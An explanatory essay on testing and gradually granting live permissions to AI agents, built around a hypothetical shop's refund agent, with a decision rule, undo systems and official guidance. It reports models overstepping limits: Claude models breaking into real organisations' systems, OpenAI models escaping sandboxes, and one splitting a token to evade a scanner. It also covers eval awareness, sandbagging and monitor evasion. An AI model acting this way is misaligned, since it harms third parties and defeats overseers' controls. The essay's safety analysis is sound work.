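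The third method, called steering, strengthens or weakens patterns in a model's internal activity. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering models' awareness of being tested significantly affected their safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models. When Anthropic weakened the patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The change had limited effects on other tests. An earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also found more misbehaviour, along with less stated awareness.

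Steering may, however, change a model's behaviour without changing whether it believes the situation is real. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the units in QwQ-32B, an open model, that were most or least active when it wrote about being tested. Holding those units at their usual level nearly eliminated such remarks, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even in runs that contained no remarks about a test, and the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half of it came from a direct effect on refusal, because the same units contribute to both the remarks and refusal. A steered model may therefore comply more often because steering has weakened its refusals, whether or not it takes the user to be real.

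Anthropic raises the related possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do this with real users too, and suppressing the suspicion would make the model look worse than it would be in live use.

### Worse in the test than at work

These experiments all vary conditions inside a test, but a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites, compared a test with real work. They gave six models a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" and matched it with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae reports that every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. References to being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

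Success seems to have depended on what the model's reasoning identified as the aim of the test. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it supposed the aim was resisting prompt injection. A model on guard against planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file. At the shop, an agent with the same suspicion might ignore a genuine request, noted on an order, for staff to hold the refund.

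*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also separates awareness by the purpose the model attributes to the test. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. Both results are correlations, and Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately. Still, the results undermine the common assumption that a model always behaves at its best when tested. The shop can't correct for awareness by adding a safety margin to the staged error rate, because the true rate might be lower.

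### Making a test harder to recognise

One response is to build scenarios from real work. When each case needs only one action, a shadow run gives the agent hardly any clue that it is being tested. The agent can receive the same prompt, customer message and order record as in live use, and the run differs only after it proposes an action. The shop could still reveal the test by naming the tool `dry_run_refund` or by mentioning a trial in the prompt. In longer cases, some software has to reply after the first withheld action, and an invented reply can reveal the test. OpenAI warns that models may spot even simulations based on real anonymised conversations if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent.

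The temptations that testers most want to study are also rare in real traffic, so testers have to invent them. To test whether Astra would take a forbidden shortcut, OpenAI planted a second answer in the software around some very hard security problems. Astra never tried to take it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. That reasoning can't explain the whole result, because Astra also left the planted answer alone in runs where it didn't mention grading. But it might have recognised the test without mentioning it.

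Testers can check how realistic a scenario is, for instance by asking a model whether a transcript looks like a test. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so a convincing inbox may not help if the agent's task is one that no shop would give it.

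When Claude Opus 4.8 showed more stated awareness of being tested than recent models, Anthropic used internal pilots and test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports good results but expresses doubt that this approach solves the problem. Another common precaution is to keep only the runs in which the model never mentions a test. Anthropic did this when selecting case studies for a 2026 audit, but cautioned that it was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Realism checks also need to be repeated with each new model, because a newer model may recognize an artificial scenario that an earlier one did not.

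### Testing the gate instead of the agent

The shop can avoid part of the problem by using staged runs to test its gate. A rule that compares an amount with $100 gives the same result whatever the model has inferred about its surroundings. The tester can send the gate a $900 refund, an expired approval or a reused payment identifier directly, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. This is how He and Yu tested their gate.

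Testers can also instruct a model to try to evade a safeguard. OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, and the model sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. These monitors depend on what the model writes, so they are a weaker safeguard than a check on the payment itself.

If the model fails to get through, however, it may not have tried its hardest. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could deliberately underperform in an assessment, for example to improve its chances of deployment. Anderson's panel had already warned that failed attempts to break into a system don't show whether it is secure, and a deliberately weak attempt shows even less.

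A gate also leaves some of the agent's behaviour untested. The shop's rules would let an agent pay $90 to every customer who complained firmly enough, as long as no customer reached the weekly cap. Whether the agent would do that depends on its judgement, which the shop still needs to test with realistic cases.

### When the test was live

Models also mistake real work for a test. If the shop's agent did this at the lowest rate among the six models in real Codex use, it would still happen in about 46 of every 1,000 refunds. An agent that thinks a customer is fictional has less reason to get the payment right. The consequences can be worse when the operator mistakes real work for a test.

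In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the exercises asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

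The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop, and in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. An internal research model treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it worked out that one was unconnected to the exercise.

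Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. This explanation fits Mythos 5 and the research model better than Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic adds that newer models may respond more appropriately, but that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this.

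Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. According to Kumari, OpenAI's models had become focused on solving the evaluation and were trying to get information about it. The attack therefore doesn't seem to be explained by a mistaken belief that Hugging Face was simulated.

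The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but nobody identified them until 24 July, when Anthropic was searching 141,006 test runs. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. A shop that believed its refund agent was in staging could likewise keep paying real customers until someone compared the bank statement with the test log.

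### Sealing the staged environment

Telling an agent that a run is simulated does not restrain it and may make it less cautious, because it then has less reason to stop at something real. Anthropic suggests that its models might have behaved differently if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. A clear prompt is worth writing, but AISI's tests of Astra showed that a model can still occasionally exceed a clearly stated scope.

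The staged environment therefore needs its own enforcement point, outside the agent's control. At the shop, the network around a simulated run should refuse every connection except those to the copied database and the substitute bank. The keys in the simulation should work only on the copies. Someone also has to check for live keys before the run, because a faithful copy of the shop's system will include its configuration files, which may contain them.

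The shop needs to both remove the live keys and block network access. Claude started without credentials for the organisations it reached but obtained some as it worked, so removing the live keys would not have been enough while the network was open. A network block can fail too, as OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. If the shop's block failed, an agent without a usable payment key would find it much harder to issue a refund.

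Before a run, the shop should also test whether the staged environment is cut off from outside systems. Software inside it can try to contact the real payment provider and an outside website, and the run can start only if both attempts fail. Anthropic lists checks on every path to the internet and live monitoring of the test logs among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has isolated its Astra models more strictly and monitored all their tool use, with alerts to people who can stop it.

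Strict isolation can make it easier for an agent to recognise a test. Anthropic notes that internet access makes security tests both more realistic and more dangerous, and it has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against danger. The choice is easier for the shop, because its refund agent doesn't need to browse the internet in live use either. If the live agent works behind the same kind of network block, the staged agent can't tell from the block that it is in a test.

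## Granting live action, and the alternative of acting with undo

After the staged runs, the shop has to decide whether the agent may pay a customer. The sixth premise is that the gain from separation and staging outweighs the delay and lost flexibility. Whether it does depends on the action. Staff can correct a wrong order note in seconds, but they can't recall an email that went to a stranger. The shop can therefore grant live permissions for one class of action at a time and ask for more evidence where mistakes are harder to reverse.

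### Opening one class at a time

The agent already has read-only access in a shadow run. Reading changes nothing in the order database, but an agent that has read one customer's file can reveal its contents to another, so the shop needs evidence that the agent keeps customers' information separate. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes an example from a property developer that tested an internal agent. The testers logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about parts of the business that each account could not see. For example, a tester using an account cleared only for property data would ask about a hotel's revenue. The shop could have one test customer ask about another's order in the same way.

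Reversible writes come next, such as adding a note to an order or changing its status to "awaiting photograph". The shop needs a clean shadow run and evidence that the reversal works. It can make the change in a copy of the database, undo it, and compare the result with the original. It also has to check for effects outside the database. If a status change triggers an automatic email to the customer, restoring the status won't unsend the email.

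After that, the agent could start paying small refunds, perhaps up to $20 each on a random 5% of tickets, with a total limit of $200 a day. It first needs a clean shadow run and a separate simulated test of the payment software, which a shadow run never uses. The daily limit caps the loss if both tests missed something. Live refunds then show what staging could not, such as whether payments match the bank statement, how customers reply, and whether fraudsters have noticed. If all goes well, the shop can raise either the refund amount or the share of tickets. Raising both at once would make a new problem harder to trace.

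The agent gets permission for irreversible acts last, and a person must approve each one, so the shop has to test the reviewers as well as the agent. IMDA recommends recording how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how long they take, because few rejections or very fast replies may mean that they approve without reading. Few rejections may also mean that the agent is good, and planted mistakes, as in the shadow run, would help the shop tell which.

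Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's collection, used a similar scheme when it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

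Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible, but this is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, an administrator can withdraw it, but that person may already have read confidential files.

### What sends the agent back to staging

IMDA suggests reviewing an agent again when its model, tools, surroundings or legal requirements change, or when its performance falls. It allows a lighter review for small prompt changes and suggests a full one for a new model or greater autonomy.

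When the model changes, every class of action should go back to running in shadow, because the clean record covers only the old model. The old version can keep paying refunds in the meantime, provided that the supplier lets the shop stay on a fixed version.

A new tool can affect classes that the shop has already opened, so the shop needs to test again even if the tool only gives read-only access. For example, if the shop gives the agent a web browser to track parcels, anyone who can edit a page the agent visits can plant instructions, and customer data can leak in the web addresses the agent requests.

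If a new rule raises the shop's refund limit from $100 to $150, the agent can make payments that no staged run has covered. If the rule lowers the limit to $80, the gate permits nothing new, and the earlier record covers the payments it still allows. But the shop would want to see what the agent does when the gate refuses a $90 refund that used to go through.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule can connect the evidence to the decision. The shop opens a class of action when

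*v* > *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*.

Here *v* is the value of letting the agent take one such action, *p* is the upper bound on the violation rate, *L* is the loss from a violation, *r* is the share of that loss the shop can undo, and *c* is the cost of checking one action. The rule is only an illustration, and the dollar figures below are invented.

Suppose staged runs have given *p* = 0.1% both for $100 refunds and for deletions of a customer database the shop no longer needs. That takes about 3,000 clean, independent cases of each. A refund by the agent saves $4 of staff time, but a bad one loses the full $100. A deletion saves an administrator $50 of work, but deleting the wrong database costs $2 million.

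| Action | *v* | *p* | *L* | *r* | *c* | *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c* | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 refund | $4 | 0.1% | $100 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.60 | Yes |
| Deletion, no backup | $50 | 0.1% | $2 million | 0 | $5 | $2,005 | No |
| Deletion, backup recovers 90% of the loss | $50 | 0.1% | $2 million | 0.9 | $5 | $205 | No |
| Same, with a reviewer who stops nine in ten bad deletions | $50 | 0.01% | $2 million | 0.9 | $25 | $45 | Just |

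The same clean record justifies the refund but not the deletion. Solving the rule for the violation rate gives the highest acceptable rate, (*v* − *c*)/((1 − *r*)*L*). For the refund, this is 3.5%, and about 86 clean cases would be enough to rule out a rate that high. For the deletion without a backup, it is 0.00225%, which would take more than 133,000 clean cases to rule out. No shop deletes that many databases, and a clean record on refunds can't substitute for one on deletions.

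Even if fraudsters avoided the shadow run, they would have to raise the violation rate to 35 times its upper bound before the refund class stopped paying for itself.

The rule works with averages, so it suits small, frequent losses better than rare, ruinous ones. If a $2 million loss would close the shop, an average cost of $45 hardly makes the risk acceptable. The rule also treats violations as separate events, although a single fault could produce hundreds of bad refunds overnight. Even if the average cost were the same, the shop would want a daily limit to stop those payments.

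### Acting first and undoing later

In the rule, lowering *p* takes more staging. Raising *r* reduces the expected loss just as well, and some researchers have proposed relying on that instead. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described a system that lets an agent act and then lets a person undo the result. They argue that people find it hard to judge code before it runs and much easier to judge its results, just as you learn more about a cake by tasting it than by checking the recipe. They accept that for some work, such as an audit report, the process may matter more than the result.

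When an agent calls an online service, GoEX looks in a table for a call that would reverse the action. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once for each new kind of action. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and forbid any action not in it. The reversal has to match the details of the original action. For example, "delete Slack message" isn't enough to reverse "send Slack message", because the command may need to specify how many messages to delete.

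For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In one, the model writes a command to reverse the change, and the software tests it on a small mock database. In the other, the database keeps the transaction open until the user commits the change or rolls it back. This second method is more reliable, though other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. It is also close to staging, since nothing is final until a person approves it, but the person judges a real result instead of a forecast.

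For actions that can't be undone, GoEX relies on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, in which the user decides how much harm to risk and limits the agent's access to match. Someone might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse the agent access to their bank account. GoEX implements this by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only that service's credentials. This text match might release the bank's credentials for a request that only mentions the bank in passing.

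Damage confinement restricts irreversible actions much as graded permissions do. The two approaches differ on reversible actions, which GoEX would allow without a long staged run first. That seems right for order notes. A few wrong notes do the shop little harm, and live use shows what happens after each one, which a shadow run can't. But Patil and colleagues do not report how often their reversals succeed, so their work supports the design more than it supports any particular value of *r*.

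### Transactions for agents

Later systems borrow the saga, a technique Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. Suppose the shop's agent handles a return by reserving a refund, booking a courier and paying the customer. If the payment fails, the software cancels the courier and then releases the reservation.

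*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems of this type. In SagaLLM, a model writes the compensating steps when setting up the workflow, and the software runs them in reverse order after a failure. In STRATUS, an undo agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if the system's condition gets worse. *POLAR* objects that reviewers can inspect these recovery paths only after the fact. Its own system works out the recovery steps before acting, so a person can read them before approving. At the shop, an approval request for a return could list the steps that would reverse it, and a reviewer who noticed a missing step would know to look harder.

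*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) tries other remedies before it reverses anything. When a step fails and the error looks temporary, the software retries the step. If that doesn't work, a model suggests an alternative. The software compensates for the completed steps only if these remedies fail, starting with the steps that depend on others. It then tells the model what happened so that the model can make a new plan.

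Retries still need the same protection against double payment. Returning an agent to an earlier saved state carries a similar risk, because the agent may repeat a payment it made after the save. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that to prevent this, the software has to record which actions have already taken effect outside the system.

*Atomix* (2026) tested how well such software copes with faults by making 30% of tool calls fail in 30 retail tasks from τ-bench. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates, remnants or unfinished compensation. Atomix achieved this in 57% of tasks, compared with 0% to 7% for six of the seven alternatives, including an ordinary saga. Atomix helped most when an action had taken effect but the reply never arrived.

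With 30 tasks, Atomix's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%, but the gap between it and those six alternatives is too large to be chance. The other 43% of tasks did not end cleanly. The agent might have failed some of them even without faults, so 57% is not strictly a recovery rate.

Reversal can be very fast. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, which ran fixed sequences of steps without a language model. The reversal took 2.9% of the recovery time, and most of the rest went on running the step that failed and checking that the task could continue. In runs with a model, Cordon also cut the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) by 23.6% to 28.4%, because it stopped unsafe runs early. Cordon was slowest on jobs that deleted many things at once. Like GoEX's second method for databases, it can discard changes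 before they become final, which helps to explain why it is faster than a remedy such as asking a customer to return $80.

There are few measurements of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback in 27 of 435 works, almost all of which described a mechanism without measuring how often it restored the system. The tests of Atomix are also limited because they used deliberately broken tool calls, which usually leave some sign for the software to react to. A $90 refund to a dishonest customer goes through without an error, so the software has nothing to react to until a person notices. A high success rate on broken calls is therefore weak evidence of how much of a bad decision the shop could undo.

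### What no undo reaches

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. It also identifies rollback as the part of its design that existing software is furthest from supporting.

A refund belongs in the middle group. The shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may have spent it. Sent messages and disclosed data belong in the last group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that shows how quickly disclosure becomes permanent. OpenAI told a model working on a public benchmark to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public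 site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then submitted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by a competitor's AI model.

Closing the submission was the right compensating action and worked as designed, but people who had read the method still knew it and had it in their programs. Emailing a customer's file to a stranger would also be a disclosure that no later action could fully undo.

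An action may also become harder to undo because other people or agents build on it. If the refund agent changes a delivery address and a second agent ships the parcel, restoring the old address won't bring the parcel back. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that when several agents act at once, reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

Finally, people can undo an action only after they notice it, so *r* in the decision rule depends on how soon someone checks. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. The shop might recover most of a mistaken refund within an hour but almost none after 72 days, so comparing the agent's log with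 the bank statement every day may improve *r* more than better undo software would.

### What waiting costs

The decision rule can also be used to estimate the cost of delay. With the invented figures above, each $100 refund is worth at least $3.40 to the shop after checking and expected losses. If the agent could handle 1,000 refunds a day, another 30 days in shadow would cost at least $102,000. If those 30 days were clean, the upper bound on losses would fall from 10 cents to about 1 cent a refund, or by $91 a day, so the extra month would take about three years to pay for itself.

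The calculation assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. A longer run is worth more if it will include something new, such as Christmas returns. The shop can also release partially, paying a small share of refunds live while the rest stay in shadow. None of this matters much for the database deletion, because if the shop deletes one old database a year, waiting another year costs $50.

Real figures for the cost of delay are scarce. IMDA reports that Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. If the old system would otherwise have stayed in use, each month of delay would have cost about $10,000 in fees. But this is a company's account of a successful project, and it leaves out the cost of running the agent and of its mistakes. It shows what a company can gain from an agent, which is only indirect evidence of what it loses by waiting.

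A slow gate may also lead staff to work around it. At the shop, someone with a long queue might paste complaints into a private chatbot, which has no gate. The evidence for this is indirect. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in stages from October 2025. IMDA says GovTech later dropped a complicated setup that developers had to install to connect approved tools, and let some commands run in a sandbox without constant requests for approval. GovTech evidently thought that friction threatened adoption, but IMDA doesn't report how many developers avoided the controls. The US standards agency NIST warns that falling back on outdated security practices could erode the value of agents, but this is also a judgement with no measurement behind it.

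Long staging may also tune the rules to cases that never occur and miss the problems that arise in live use. There is some evidence for this. ActGov's rules, which had been fitted to one benchmark, left an agent able to complete only a tenth of the ordinary tasks on another. OpenAI also reports that improving a model on tests drawn from real incidents made it behave more safely once deployed, but it gives no figures for the size of the benefit.

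### A pause and a shelved release

The real incidents came from a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for long periods. After its usual evaluations, OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model, and then saw behaviour that the evaluations had missed. Besides making the GitHub submission, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked a message because it contained an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. As with a refund split into smaller amounts, each step could look acceptable on its own.

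OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

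This supports the return to staging, though the only public account of the results is OpenAI's own, and it contains no rates. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. One miss rated as low severity was a command to kill every process the model was permitted to kill on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out.

The episode also partly supports the rival view, because the failures appeared only after the model had real work to do, and more of the same evaluations might never have found them. But using the model live to look for failures was tolerable only because access was limited and people were watching, and even then the disclosure of the method on GitHub could not be undone.

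Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### What official guidance asks for

In its framework, IMDA asks organisations to assess an agent's risks before live use, including whether its actions are reversible, and to give it only the tools and data it needs. They should then test the whole workflow in conditions close to real use, and check that the agent asks for approval where it should. IMDA then recommends a gradual release that limits the users, tools or systems involved. GovTech, for example, began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and allowed no connections to outside tool servers.

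IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. Elsewhere, it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop's $100 threshold fits the second description, and the decision rule may explain why small payments can be an exception.

In the United States, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. (Federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", so the document uses the term "SI agents".) According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent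 Goes Off-Script* adds that, before a restart, organisations should check that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, much as OpenAI did.

The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them, such as the shop. The definition of an incident excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because the attacker's text counts as an instruction. A $900 refund prompted by a line in a customer's message would not be an incident, even though it is one of the shop's main worries.

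NIST's guidance on agent identity, published on 27 October, is closer to the shop's needs. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants an agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and wants people to become involved as the stakes rise. NIST also wants an agent's permissions kept separate from what it decides to try, which separates policy from planning. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans further guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, and that participants at its workshop warned that such failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

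The Singaporean and US guidance both leave the final judgement of risk to the organisation. IMDA asks it to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and under the US practices, senior leaders should be satisfied with that risk. The shop's managers would have to estimate *L* and *r* themselves. They can at least test *r* for the database by restoring it from a backup before anyone lets the agent delete it.
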